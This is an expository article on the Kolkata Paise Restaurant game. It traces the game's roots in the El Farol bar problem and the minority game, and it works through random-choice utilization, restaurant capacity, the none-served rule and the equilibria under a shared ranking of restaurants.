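# The Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem: many agents, limited-capacity restaurants and no second chance

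## The game and how it extends the minority game

The Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem is a game in which many agents compete for places at many restaurants without being able to agree beforehand who goes where. Each day, all the agents choose a restaurant at the same time, and each restaurant can feed only one agent. In the standard version there are as many restaurants as agents, so everyone could eat, but some agents usually go hungry because two or more choose the same restaurant and leave another empty. A group of physicists and economists, most of them working in Kolkata, introduced the problem in 2007. It developed from two older models of crowding, the El Farol bar problem and the minority game. It belongs to both game theory and statistical physics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of large systems from that of their many small parts.

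### The lunch break and the rules

"Paise Restaurants", also known as "Paise Hotels", were very cheap eating places in Kolkata where daily labourers ate, all charging the same fixed price. (Paise are the smallest Indian coins.) *The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and Resource Utilization* (Chakrabarti, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2007) describes how a labourer would walk to one of them at lunchtime, to save the fare, and would miss lunch if more people had arrived than the place could feed. Walking on to another restaurant would have made him late back to work. Some restaurants served tastier food than others, and the labourers broadly agreed on which ones.

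Ghosh, Chatterjee and colleagues (2010), in *Statistics of the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem*, give hospital beds as another example of the same structure. A society provides beds in every locality, but patients travel to hospitals with a better reputation, compete there with the local patients, and leave beds in their own localities empty.

The formal game covers a single day. Let there be N agents and N restaurants, and number the restaurants from 1 (the best) to N (the worst). Each agent names one restaurant. An agent who turns out to be alone at restaurant k gets the meal, and with it a utility u_k, a number that expresses how much the agent values eating there. If n agents arrive at the same restaurant, the restaurant draws one of them at random and serves that one. The others go hungry and get zero. Each of the n agents therefore has a chance of 1/n of getting u_k, and an expected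 payoff of

u_k / n.

If three agents choose the same restaurant and its meal is worth 6, each has an expected payoff of 2, although one of them will get 6 and the other two will get nothing.

Game theorists call this single day a one-shot game. In the repeated game, the same agents play every day and can use the previous day's result to guide their choice. Most of the research concerns the repeated game, but readers first need four terms from the analysis of the one-shot game.

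Utilization, written f, is the fraction of restaurants that serve someone. If ten agents spread themselves over seven of ten restaurants, f is 0.7 and seven agents eat. Welfare is the sum of all the agents' expected payoffs. The n agents at restaurant k each expect u_k/n, which adds up to u_k however large n is, so welfare equals the total utility of the restaurants with at least one visitor. Crowding therefore reduces welfare only by leaving other restaurants empty. When all meals are equally good, welfare is proportional to utilization. Otherwise, two days with the same utilization can differ in welfare, because leaving the best restaurant empty loses more utility than leaving the worst one empty.

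In an efficient assignment, every agent is at a different restaurant, so everyone eats and welfare is as high as possible. Chakrabarti and colleagues count N! efficient assignments among the N^N possible outcomes. With ten agents, that is 3,628,800 out of ten billion, or about one in 2,750, and the share shrinks roughly as e^(−N) as the number of agents grows.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In a pure equilibrium, each agent picks one option for certain. In a mixed equilibrium, agents randomize, with probabilities that leave each of them no reason to prefer another choice. Equilibrium differs from efficiency, which concerns how well the agents do together. In many games an outcome can have one property without the other, but here the two are closely related. Suppose all meals are worth 1. Two agents who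 share a restaurant expect half a meal each, and either could get a whole one by moving to an empty restaurant, so that outcome is not an equilibrium. In an efficient assignment, an agent who moved would give up a certain meal for a half chance of another. Every efficient assignment is therefore an equilibrium, and this remains true when the restaurants are ranked, as long as the best meal is worth less than twice the worst.

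### El Farol

The older of the game's two ancestors comes from economics. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to go to El Farol, a real bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that had Irish music on Thursdays. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come. They cannot talk to each other beforehand and know only the attendance in past weeks. Arthur remarked that the reader might recognise the problem in "noontime lunch-room crowding", more than a decade before the Kolkata problem appeared in the literature.

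Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026), in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, specify the payoffs. Someone who goes to the bar gains a positive amount U if attendance is at or below a threshold L, and loses an amount C if it is above. Someone who stays at home gets zero either way.

Arthur was interested in this problem because no forecast can be right if everybody holds it. Everyone goes if they all expect few people, and nobody goes if they all expect a crowd. There is therefore no single correct way to reason out the answer, so Arthur gave each simulated agent a small private set of rules of thumb, such as "the same as last week", "the average of the last four weeks" and "a mirror image around 50 of last week". Each agent acted on whichever rule had recently been most accurate. Attendance kept fluctuating, but its average settled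 at 60. Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues (2013) later qualified this result in *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models*, a review of this family of models. They attribute the average of 60 to the unbiased pool from which Arthur drew the rules, and note that agents with other pools can do worse.

A single evening at the bar has an ordinary equilibrium in which all 100 people go with the same probability. Chakraborti and colleagues give that probability as L/N, or 0.6, which is a good approximation when a pleasant evening is about as enjoyable as a crowded one is unpleasant. If the crowded evening is much more unpleasant than that, the equilibrium probability is lower. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *The El Farol Bar Problem*, Arthur wanted a toy problem that would show economists how indeterminate an outcome can be when it depends on everyone's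 expectations, so he was not looking for an equilibrium of this kind.

### The minority game

In 1997 Challet and Zhang, two physicists at the University of Fribourg, simplified the bar problem further in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. An odd number of players choose between two sides, A and B. Those on the side with fewer players win a point each, and the others get nothing. Two identical options replace going to the bar and staying home, and neither is safe, because whether a side is good depends on how many players choose it.

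Because N is odd, one side always has fewer players. If N = 2k+1, at most k players can win, which happens when the split is k against k+1. With 1,001 players, the maximum is 500 points. If one player is alone on a side, that player wins the only point. Challet and Zhang call this a huge waste, since hundreds more could have joined that side and won too. If everyone picks the same side, nobody wins. Each winner gets one point however many others win, so the group does best when the sides are as nearly equal as possible.

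Physicists usually write the choices as +1 and −1 and call their sum A, which is near zero when the sides are balanced. A common payoff for an agent who chose a is −a·A, which is positive on the smaller side and negative on the larger one. The payoffs of all agents sum to −A², which is negative for any odd N. The review by Chakraborti and colleagues therefore describes the minority game as a negative-sum game and uses the fluctuations of A to measure the agents' collective loss.

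With 2k+1 agents, the pure equilibria are the splits with exactly k agents on one side. Kets (2007), in *The minority game*, counts them as twice the number of ways to choose k agents out of 2k+1, and points out that they are weak. A loser who switches sides puts its new side in the majority and loses again, so it does no better or worse by moving. Kets and Voorneveld (2007), in *Congestion, equilibrium and learning*, worked out the mixed equilibria. In the simplest, every agent tosses a fair coin. In others, k agents stay on each side for certain and the last agent chooses between the sides with any probabilities, since it will be in the majority either way.

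As with El Farol, most of the work on the minority game has been about learning. Challet and Zhang gave each agent a few fixed tables that prescribed a choice for every possible record of the last M winning sides. The agent followed whichever table had the best score so far. With 1,001 agents, the numbers on each side fluctuated less with M = 8 than with M = 6, and less still with M = 10. Although the agents were selfish and had no way to cooperate, they came to share the available points rather better.

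### From many bars to single seats

Minority games with more than two options existed before 2007. In *How To Attain Maximum Profit In Minority Game?*, players choose among N_c alternatives, and Chakraborti and colleagues list a handful of other minority games with three or more options. In all of these games, the number of options stays fixed while the number of agents can grow without limit.

The first version with Kolkata in its name was a different kind of model. In *Kolkata Restaurant Problem as a generalised El Farol Bar Problem* (2007), Bikas Chakrabarti, a physicist at the Saha Institute of Nuclear Physics in Kolkata, wanted to explain stock prices. The bar represents a stock, going to it is buying and staying at home is selling, and a city with many restaurants is a market with many stocks. Each of the n restaurants has its own threshold for how large a crowd it can take before its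 customers become unhappy. The crowd starts out evenly spread. Wherever it exceeds the threshold, the disappointed diners stay away for the next T evenings, the restaurant drops out of service, and its customers spread evenly over the remaining restaurants, which are then fuller and may fail too.

One can follow this cascade exactly when T is infinite and the thresholds lie evenly between 0 and 1. Let p be the initial crowd per restaurant and U_t the fraction of restaurants still in service after t evenings. The crowd per open restaurant is p/U_t, every restaurant with a threshold below that fails, and so

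U_{t+1} = 1 − p/U_t.

For p = 0.16, the fraction of restaurants in service falls from 1 to 0.84, then to about 0.81, and settles at 0.8. Above a critical value of p = 1/4, it keeps falling until every restaurant in the city has closed. Chakrabarti was interested in the size of the cascades just below that value. The frequency of large cascades is inversely proportional to the cube of their size. Researchers had found the same pattern in large stock-market movements, but the minority game had failed to reproduce it.

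Very little of this remains in the later game. In the first version, diners follow a fixed rule of avoidance and otherwise choose at random. They have no payoffs and no ranking of restaurants, and a restaurant can satisfy all its diners as long as their number is below the threshold. The first version is closer to a model of breaking materials, from which Chakrabarti took the mathematics, than to a game in the economist's sense.

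Chakrabarti developed the game with single seats later the same year with Anindya Sundar Chakrabarti, Arnab Chatterjee and Manipushpak Mitra. They dropped the thresholds and boycotts, gave each restaurant a capacity of one, set the number of restaurants equal to the number of agents, and added a ranking that all agents share. They also defined the one-shot game, with its payoffs and equilibria, before simulating the repeated one. The article appeared in *Physica A* in 2009, and later authors use the name Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem for this formulation. According to *The Saga of KPR* (2017), the purpose was now to apply statistical analysis to a large-scale coordination game, and no longer involved stock prices.

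### What the restaurant game shares with its ancestors

All three are congestion games, in which an agent does worse when more agents make the same choice. Kets and Voorneveld observe that agents in such games have to coordinate on making different choices, and that this seems to be harder than coordinating on the same one. If all commuters expect road A to be full, they all take road B. A shared habit or an obvious favourite, which would help people who want to meet, hurts people who want to avoid each other. This effect is especially strong in the restaurant game because a common ranking gives everyone the same favourite.

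In both games, the pure equilibria are hard to find because there are a great many of them and nothing in the rules singles one out. Kets concludes that agents in the minority game who cannot talk beforehand lack the information to carry out any particular one. The same is true of the N! efficient assignments when the restaurants are all alike. Ranking the restaurants does not help much, because it does not determine which agent should go to which restaurant.

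Chakrabarti and colleagues name two differences from the minority game: there are many options instead of two, and the agents rank them. Ghosh and colleagues use the physicists' term "macroscopic" for the size of the choice set, meaning that it grows in step with the number of agents. This affects how well random choice works. If 1,001 agents play the minority game by tossing coins, the two sides will typically differ by about 25, so about 488 agents win where 500 could have. As a share of the population, this loss vanishes as the population grows, because chance variations even out in a large crowd. In the restaurant game, each restaurant gets only one agent on average, however many agents play, so chance can easily leave one restaurant empty and send two agents to another. As a result, only about 63% of the agents eat when they all choose at random, however large N is.

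A further difference, which Chakrabarti and colleagues do not put on their list, seems to me the most important for welfare.

Another difference, which Chakrabarti and colleagues do not list, probably matters most for welfare. More than half of the agents in the minority game lose every time, whatever they do, whereas all of the agents in the restaurant game can win at once. There are enough meals for everyone, so agents go hungry only when they fail to spread out across the restaurants.

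### Three agents and two agents

With three agents, for example, each agent picks one of two sides in the minority game and one of three restaurants in the restaurant game.

| | Minority game | Restaurant game |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 2 | 3 |
| Possible outcomes | 8 | 27 |
| Most agents who can win | 1 | 3 |
| Outcomes with that many winners | 6 | 6 |
| All other outcomes | 2, with no winner | 18 with two winners, 3 with one |

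When three agents play the minority game by tossing coins, they reach the best outcome three times out of four, but that outcome has only one winner. When three agents choose at random among three restaurants that each serve one person, they reach an efficient assignment only 6 times in 27. In the most common failure, two agents choose the same restaurant and the third chooses another, so two agents still eat, which is more than can win in the three-player minority game.

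The equilibria also differ in whether an agent loses by deviating. Suppose that in the minority game agent 1 is on the left and agents 2 and 3 are on the right. Agent 2 can move to the left without any loss to itself, which makes agent 3 the winner instead of agent 1. In the restaurant game, with three equally good meals, an agent who leaves its own restaurant for another agent's cuts its expected payoff from 1 to 1/2.

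Vemula and Biswas (2025), in *Efficient strategy for Parallel Minority Games*, discuss rules of behaviour that bring the minority game to its most even split and then freeze it there. The same agents win every day and the same slightly larger group keeps losing, until agents who move at random are added. A frozen efficient assignment in the restaurant game is much less harsh, because everyone eats every day and the only unfairness is that some always eat better than others.

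Two agents can play the restaurant game, but not the minority game, which requires an odd number of agents. Suppose the better meal is worth 3 and the other 2. If the agents go to different restaurants, one gets 3 and the other gets 2. If both go to the better restaurant, each has an expected payoff of 1.5, and if both go to the worse one, each has an expected payoff of 1. The game has two pure equilibria, in which the agents choose different restaurants, and each agent prefers the one in which it gets the better meal. This makes it an anti-coordination game. The best-known game of this kind is Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

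The game resembles Chicken in that it has those two lopsided equilibria and nothing to decide who gives way, but some of the payoffs differ. In Chicken, two drivers who both swerve do fairly well, and each does better than if only that driver had swerved. Here, two agents who both choose the worse restaurant get the lowest payoff in the game. If the two meals are equally good, neither agent has to give way, because both want to be apart and neither minds who goes where.

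The game also has a mixed equilibrium, which gives a first idea of how much agents lose when they don't coordinate. Each agent goes to the better restaurant with probability 0.8. If its opponent does this, an agent expects 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 from the better restaurant and 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 from the worse one, so it has no reason to change. The two agents choose the same restaurant 68% of the time, so expected total welfare is 3.6, compared with 5 under an efficient assignment. Each agent also expects less than the 2 it would get at the worse restaurant in a pure equilibrium.

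### Whether it is a minority game

The restaurant game has different rules from a minority game with several options, although writers often treat it as one. In a minority game, only the agents at the least crowded option win. In the restaurant game, one agent eats at each restaurant that anyone chooses. If five agents split two, two and one among three restaurants, three of them eat, but only one would win under the minority rule. When every agent is alone at a restaurant, there is no minority or majority. *Development of Econophysics* (2021), an account of this research from Kolkata, describes the agents' aim as being on the "minority choice side", which is not literally accurate.

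The label fits better in the looser sense that Chakraborti and colleagues propose in their review. They see a minority mechanism wherever a population organizes itself around some level of a resource, as the bar-goers do around the 60 places at El Farol. On that view, each restaurant is a small El Farol with room for one, and the whole game is N such bars with no option of staying at home. This makes the restaurant game closer to the El Farol problem than to the minority game. *DKPRG or how to succeed in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant game* (2021) similarly describes the restaurant game and the minority game as separate variants of El Farol.

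The two games are similar enough to share methods. Vemula and Biswas describe how researchers applied a rule from the restaurant game to the minority game. Under this rule, agents use the size of the crowd to decide how likely they are to move. They reached the most even split extremely fast, in a time that grows only as log log N, but they needed more information than Challet and Zhang's agents, who learned which side had won but not by how much.

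Polenakis and colleagues define the restaurant game so that nobody eats at a restaurant where two or more agents arrive, which brings it even closer to the minority game. Under this none-served rule, if three agents split two and one, only the lone agent wins, as in the minority game, though all three can still win if they choose different restaurants. The rule changes both the payoffs and the utilization, so figures from studies that use it are not comparable with those from the original game, in which one member of every crowd gets the meal.

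### The standard assumptions

The game in its usual form rests on these assumptions:

- **Capacity of one.** Each restaurant serves one agent a day and picks at random, without regard to who the agents are, if several come.
- **Equal numbers.** There are as many restaurants as agents, and N is large.
- **Common ranking.** All agents value the restaurants alike, from u_1 for the best down to u_N for the worst, and any meal is better than none. All meals cost the same, so budgets play no part.
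- **Common starting point.** No restaurant is nearer to one agent than to another.
- **No second chance.** An agent who fails to get a meal at one restaurant cannot try another that day.
- **Simultaneous choice without communication.** Agents cannot make agreements, and nobody directs them.
- **A public record.** Everyone knows how many agents went to each restaurant on earlier days.
- **Repetition.** The same agents play the same one-shot game every day.

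## Limited capacity and the cost of choosing at random

The simplest strategy that requires no communication between agents is to pick a restaurant at random, with equal probability for each. Chakraborti and colleagues call the outcome the "natural benchmark" of efficiency for the game. Strategies that use more information should beat it, although some do worse. For now, suppose all meals are worth the same, so welfare depends only on how many agents eat.

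### How many agents eat

Consider one restaurant. Each of the N agents goes there with probability 1/N, independently of the others, so the chance that exactly m of them arrive is given by the binomial formula

P(m) = C(N, m) (1/N)^m (1 − 1/N)^(N−m),

where C(N, m) is the number of ways to pick m agents out of N. The restaurant stays empty if every agent goes elsewhere, which happens with probability (1 − 1/N)^N. Average utilization is therefore

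f = 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N.

Two agents choose different restaurants half the time, and then both eat. Otherwise only one does, so the utilization f averages 0.75. For three agents the formula gives 19/27, or 0.704, and for ten it gives 0.651. As N grows, (1 − 1/N)^N approaches 1/e (e ≈ 2.718), so f approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. Chakrabarti and colleagues derived this limit in their original article, where they called random choice the "no learning" strategy.

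For large N, the binomial formula approaches the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when it has many independent chances to happen, each of them unlikely. With one agent per restaurant on average, the probability that a restaurant gets m visitors is P(m) = e^(−1)/m!. With 1,000 agents and 1,000 restaurants, about 368 restaurants get no visitors on a typical day, another 368 get one, 184 get two, 61 get three, and 19 get four or more. The number of agents who go hungry equals the number of empty restaurants, so it is also about 368.

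Many agents miss lunch even though the average restaurant has exactly one visitor. That average includes empty restaurants, so the restaurant an agent picks is more crowded on average. The agent will find almost one other agent there, since each of the N − 1 others comes with probability 1/N. The agent is alone with probability 0.368, has one rival with probability 0.368, and has two with probability 0.184. Its chance of a meal is 0.368 + 0.368/2 + 0.184/3 and so on, which again adds up to 0.632.

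The agents cannot do better with another set of probabilities if they all use the same set and choose independently. Suppose they shift some probability from a quiet restaurant to a popular one. The popular restaurant gains little because it probably had a visitor already, while the quiet one becomes more likely to stand empty. In an example from Chakraborti and colleagues, the probabilities rise evenly from almost nothing at the least popular restaurant to twice the average at the most popular, and utilization falls to about 0.57.

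### Good days and bad days

Utilization varies little from day to day when N is large. The number of empty restaurants has a variance of about N(1/e)(1 − 2/e), or 0.097N, which is less than half of what it would be if restaurants were empty independently of one another. Agents who avoid one restaurant must go to another, so an empty restaurant makes it slightly more likely that another has a visitor. The standard deviation of the utilization f is about 0.31/√N, which is 0.01 for 1,000 agents and 0.1 for ten. On about 19 days out of 20, between 613 and 652 of 1,000 agents eat. Chakrabarti and colleagues simulated a million days with 1,000 agents and found the expected bell-shaped distribution around 0.63.

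For all 1,000 agents to eat, the number served would have to be about 37 standard deviations above its average. Even with ten agents, only about one outcome in 2,750 is an efficient assignment. Ten agents choosing afresh every day would wait an average of about seven and a half years for a day on which everyone ate, and twenty would wait about 118,000 years.

For large N the probability of an efficient assignment is close to √(2πN) e^(−N). Chakrabarti and colleagues give only the exponential part, which shows how fast the probability falls but is too small by a factor of eight when N is 10. For 1,000 agents the chance is roughly one in 10^432. Agents therefore cannot rely on luck to reach an efficient assignment, and need some way to keep the parts of a good outcome they have already found.

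### More or fewer agents than restaurants

Let L stand for the number of agents per restaurant, which is 1 in the standard game. The average number of visitors becomes L, the Poisson probability of an empty restaurant becomes e^(−L), and the share of restaurants that serve someone is

1 − e^(−L).

The share of agents who eat is this number divided by L. The two are equal only when L is 1, so for other values of L one has to say which of them "utilization" means. *Stochastic Learning in Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem* (Chakrabarti, Rajak and Sinha, 2022) uses f for both. Its formula for random choice gives the share of restaurants with a visitor, but its later definition of f divides by the number of agents. With half as many agents as restaurants, random choice gives 0.39 on the first measure and 0.79 on the second.

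| Agents per restaurant | Restaurants that serve someone | Agents who eat | Meals served, out of the most possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 79% | 79% |
| 1 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 86% | 43% | 86% |
| 3 | 95% | 32% | 95% |

The last column compares the number of meals with the most that perfect coordination could achieve, which is one per agent or one per restaurant, whichever is fewer. By this measure, random choice does worst when there are as many agents as restaurants. Agents collide less often when there are spare restaurants, and fewer restaurants stay empty when there are spare agents. The standard game's assumption of equal numbers is therefore not neutral, because it selects the case where coordination improves most on random choice.

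Making up for a lack of coordination takes a lot of spare capacity, though. For 90% of the agents to eat under random choice, there would have to be about 4.7 restaurants per agent.

### Does a larger capacity matter?

Real restaurants serve more than one customer. Three articles on the game mention this in parentheses and set it aside. Chakraborti and colleagues call the generalization to a larger capacity "trivial". *Development of Econophysics* says that any fixed number of daily servings "would not change the complexion of the problem". Chakrabarti, Rajak and Sinha make the strongest claim, that a larger number of dishes "would not affect the statistics of the game".

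It is easy to check this for random choice, and the calculation that follows is made here for that purpose. Give each restaurant c places, and let there be c agents per restaurant, so that there are still exactly enough meals for everyone. The number of visitors to a restaurant then follows a Poisson distribution with mean c:

P(m) = e^(−c) c^m / m!.

A restaurant with m visitors leaves c − m places unused if m is less than c, and none otherwise. The expected number of unused places is the sum of (c − m)P(m) from m = 0 to m = c − 1. Since mP(m) = cP(m − 1), each term equals c[P(m) − P(m − 1)]. When one adds these up, everything cancels except cP(c − 1), and P(c − 1) happens to equal P(c) when the mean is c. Dividing by the c places gives the share that stays unused, so random choice fills a share of

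1 − e^(−c) c^c / c!.

The share of places left unused equals the probability that a restaurant gets exactly as many visitors as it can serve. When each restaurant can serve only one visitor (c = 1), this probability is 1/e.

| Capacity | Places filled | Places unused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 36.8% |
| 2 | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 82.5% | 17.5% |
| 10 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 96.0% | 4.0% |

The statistics therefore change a lot with capacity. Restaurants with ten places waste about a third as large a share of their places as restaurants with one. The number of visitors to a restaurant typically differs from its average of c by about √c. Some restaurants get more than c visitors and some get fewer, and the shortfall averaged over all restaurants is about 0.4√c places, or a share of 0.4/√c. (Stirling's approximation for the factorial gives the same result, 1/√(2πc).) Waste therefore shrinks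 slowly as capacity grows, and halving it takes four times the capacity. Restaurants need about 16 places each to reduce waste to 10%, and about 1,600 to reduce it to 1%.

Full assignments also become more common when the same places are grouped into fewer restaurants. When ten agents choose at random among ten restaurants with one place each, they all eat on 0.036% of days. The figure is 1.2% for five restaurants with two places each and 25% for two restaurants with five places each.

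For any fixed capacity, the share of unused places settles at a constant level as the numbers of agents and restaurants grow. In that sense, a game with ten places per restaurant resembles the standard game more than it resembles the minority game, where the capacity of each side grows with the population.

A capacity of one is also exactly right if each agent represents a group of labourers. Chakrabarti and colleagues write that each restaurant can take a fixed number of customers, "normalized to unity". In the later accounts by Chakrabarti, Rajak and Sinha and in *Development of Econophysics*, the labourers walk to lunch in groups, and a restaurant that several groups reach has enough food for only one of them. If every group is the same size and fills a restaurant, one can treat each group as a single agent without changing the mathematics. The normalization fails when the labourers choose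 independently, because some of the chance variation then cancels out within each restaurant.

The Poisson formula applies only to random choice, so it does not show whether agents who respond to past crowds would gain more or less from extra capacity than agents who choose at random.

### When a crowd means that nobody eats

Under the none-served rule, unlike the original one, an agent eats only if it is alone. With random choice, an agent is alone if the other N − 1 agents all go elsewhere, so its chance of eating is

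(1 − 1/N)^(N−1).

This is 1/2 for two agents, 4/9 for three and 0.387 for ten, and it approaches 1/e, or about 0.368, as N grows. For large N, the same choices give a utilization of about 0.63 under the original rule and 0.37 under the none-served rule. The difference comes from the 26% of restaurants with two or more visitors, which serve a meal under the original rule but not under the none-served rule. The two utilizations are easy to confuse because they add up to 1, so 63% is both the share of restaurants in use under the original rule and the share wasted under the none-served rule.

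Under the none-served rule, an extra agent can also reduce the number of meals served, by joining someone who would have been alone at a restaurant. This can't happen under the original rule, where an extra agent either fills an empty restaurant or joins a draw that somebody would have won anyway. With L agents per restaurant, the share of restaurants that serve someone under the none-served rule is L e^(−L), which peaks at L = 1. At L = 2 it is 27%, compared with 86% under the original rule.

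Larger restaurants do not solve the problem either if the rule is extended so that nobody eats where the crowd exceeds capacity, much as nobody enjoys an overcrowded evening at El Farol. With c places and c agents per restaurant, the share of places filled is the probability that a restaurant gets fewer than c visitors. This is 37% for a capacity of one, 41% for two and 46% for ten, and it never exceeds one half. Even when restaurants are large, close to half of them get too many visitors, and their food goes to waste.

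Both rules are in current use. Harlalka and Griffin (2025), in *Multi-Group Dynamics with Tolerant Switching in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem*, assume the restaurant serves one member of the crowd and give 1 − 1/e as the expected payoff from random choice. The definition that Polenakis and colleagues published in June 2026 has the none-served rule and a benchmark of 0.368. Some articles contain both rules. Ramzan (2011), in *Three-player quantum Kolkata restaurant problem under decoherence*, describes a restaurant that serves one of its visitors at random, but gives an agent a payoff only if its choice is unique. *Development of Econophysics* describes the original rule in words, but its formula for utilization counts only restaurants with exactly one visitor.

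The choice of rule can change how much a strategy appears to improve on random choice. In *Quantum solution to a three player Kolkata restaurant problem using entangled qutrits* (Sharif and Heydari, 2011), three agents base their choices on measurements of a shared quantum system, which correlates the choices without communication. The paper uses the none-served rule, under which ordinary random choice gives each agent an expected payoff of 4/9. The quantum strategy raises this to 6/9, an improvement of 50%. With this strategy, the agents all choose different restaurants two-thirds of the time and all choose the same one the rest of the time. Under the original rule, one agent would still eat when all three chose the same restaurant, so the quantum strategy would give each agent 2/3 + 1/9, or 7/9, compared with 19/27 for random choice, an improvement of about 11%.

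The figures for learning have a similar problem. Polenakis and colleagues compare their benchmark of 0.368 with a range of 0.5 to 0.8 for agents who learn, and Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos make the same comparison in *AI-Farol* (August 2026). One source they cite for that range is the article by Ghosh and colleagues, whose results should be compared with 0.632 because they used the original rule. Against that benchmark, agents whose learning rule reaches 0.5 do worse than agents who choose at random.

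The figure of 0.8 in the article by Ghosh and colleagues comes from a rule under which agents are less likely to return to a restaurant the more crowded it was the day before. They estimate that about 60% of restaurants then have one visitor, 20% have two and 20% have none. Under the none-served rule, only the restaurants with one visitor count, so utilization would be 0.6. Learning thus raises utilization from 0.63 to 0.8 under the original rule, or from 0.37 to 0.6 under the none-served rule. Comparing 0.37 with 0.8 would mix the two rules. The same simulation can be used for both rules only because these agents respond to the size of the crowd and not to whether they ate. If agents changed restaurants after missing a meal, changing the rule about who eats would also change where they go the next day, and a new simulation would be needed.

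## The common ranking and the equilibria of a single day

In the standard game, all agents rank the restaurants in the same order, so they are tempted to crowd into the best ones. Agents who choose uniformly at random ignore this ranking. On a single day, self-interested agents can still each choose a different restaurant, but only if the best meal is not too much better than the worst. Even then, an agent cannot work out from self-interest alone which restaurant to choose.

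### Two conditions on the utilities

Chakrabarti and colleagues model the single day with a list of utilities that all agents share,

0 < u_N ≤ … ≤ u_2 ≤ u_1.

Each of n agents at restaurant k expects u_k/n, as before. Chakrabarti and colleagues call any game of this form a common preference restaurant game. It is a Kolkata Paise Restaurant game only if it also meets two conditions:

u_1 ≠ u_N and u_N > u_1/2.

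The requirement that u_1 differ from u_N excludes the case where all restaurants are equally good, which they call trivial. That case is trivial only in that it has no ranking, since agents who choose at random among identical restaurants still leave 37% of them empty. The proof below does not use this requirement.

The requirement that u_N exceed u_1/2 means that an agent would rather have a certain meal at the worst restaurant than an even chance of a meal at the best one. Chakrabarti and colleagues introduce it to express that agents prefer getting lunch to not getting it, but positive utilities are enough for that. If the worst restaurant has a utility of 2, the requirement holds when the best has a utility of 3 but not when it has a utility of 5.

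This is plausible for the labourers, because eating a dull lunch instead of a tasty one matters much less than doing an afternoon of physical work on an empty stomach. It is less obvious for hospital beds, another example from Ghosh and colleagues, because a patient might well prefer an even chance of a bed in an excellent hospital to a certain bed in a poor one.

### Why the pure equilibria are the efficient assignments

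Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the pure equilibria are exactly the N! efficient assignments.

Start with an efficient assignment, and consider the agent at restaurant j, who gets u_j for certain. Every other restaurant already has one agent, so if this agent moves to restaurant k it has to share, and expects u_k/2. But

u_k/2 ≤ u_1/2 < u_N ≤ u_j,

so the agent would lose by moving. This holds for every agent and every possible move.

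Now take an outcome that is not an efficient assignment. At least two agents are at the same restaurant, say j. Since there are as many restaurants as agents, at least one other restaurant, say k, must be empty. Each agent in the crowd at j expects at most u_j/2, and

u_j/2 ≤ u_1/2 < u_N ≤ u_k,

so any of them would gain by moving to k. The outcome is therefore not an equilibrium.

The proof also uses the equal numbers of agents and restaurants, but every pure equilibrium still has the highest possible welfare when the numbers differ. If there are fewer agents than restaurants, the same reasoning rules out crowds, and agents also leave a worse restaurant whenever a better one is empty, so in equilibrium they occupy the best restaurants, one agent at each. If there are more agents than restaurants, some crowding is unavoidable, but no restaurant stays empty, because somebody in a crowd would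 move there. In this case, however, an outcome with the highest possible welfare need not be an equilibrium. Suppose three agents choose between meals worth 3 and 2. If one agent goes to the better restaurant and two to the worse, both restaurants serve someone and welfare is 5, the maximum, but either agent at the worse restaurant could raise its expected payoff from 1 to 1.5 by moving.

### When the best meal is worth more than twice the worst

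Suppose two agents choose between restaurants with meals worth 5 and 2. If both go to the better restaurant, each has an even chance of being served and expects 2.5, which is more than the 2 available at the empty one. An agent who goes to the better restaurant alone gets 5, so going there is the best choice whatever the other agent does. In the only equilibrium, both agents go there and one always goes hungry. Their total welfare is 5, but it would be 7 if they went to different restaurants.

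An agent who moved from the crowded restaurant to the empty one would lose 0.5 and give the other agent an extra 2.5, so a self-interested agent stays even though moving would raise their combined payoff. Banerjee, Mitra and Mukherjee (2013), in *Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and the Cyclically Fair Norm*, drop the restriction on utilities and observe that every pure equilibrium can then differ from the efficient allocation.

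At the boundary, where the best meal is worth exactly twice the worst, agents are indifferent between a half chance of the better meal and the certainty of the worse one. With utilities of 4 and 2, each option has an expected utility of 2. Both agents choosing the better restaurant is therefore an equilibrium, and so are the two efficient assignments.

Whether the crowd is inefficient depends on the definition of efficiency. Chakrabarti and colleagues call an outcome "socially efficient (or Pareto efficient)" if and only if all agents are at different restaurants. Economists usually call an outcome Pareto efficient if no other outcome makes somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. The two definitions agree when u_N exceeds u_1/2. An agent that leaves a crowd for an empty restaurant then gains, the agents it leaves behind gain too, and nobody else is affected, so every crowded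 outcome is Pareto inefficient.

With utilities of 5 and 2, the definitions give different results. The crowd gives each agent 2.5. Separating them gives one agent 5 and the other 2, so one is worse off than in the crowd. No other outcome of a single day is better for both. For both to do better, the agents would need a lottery, such as a coin toss for the better restaurant, which gives each an expected 3.5, or they would have to alternate from day to day, which gives the same average. Measured by welfare, the crowd is unambiguously worse, losing 2 out of a possible 7.

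With more agents, the crowd can be much larger. If ten agents value the best meal at 10.1 and each of the other nine meals at 1, all ten go to the best restaurant, where each expects 1.01, and nine of them go hungry. Utilization is 10%, but welfare is 10.1 out of a possible 19.1, or 53%. *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage* (Collet and Korman, 2018) studies the same game under other names, with players who search sites of different value and may share what they find. It cites a general result that even the worst equilibrium achieves at least half of the maximum total welfare. Extreme utilities can reduce utilization almost to nothing, but welfare doesn't fall below half because agents crowd only where there is a lot of utility to share.

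### Agents with different tastes

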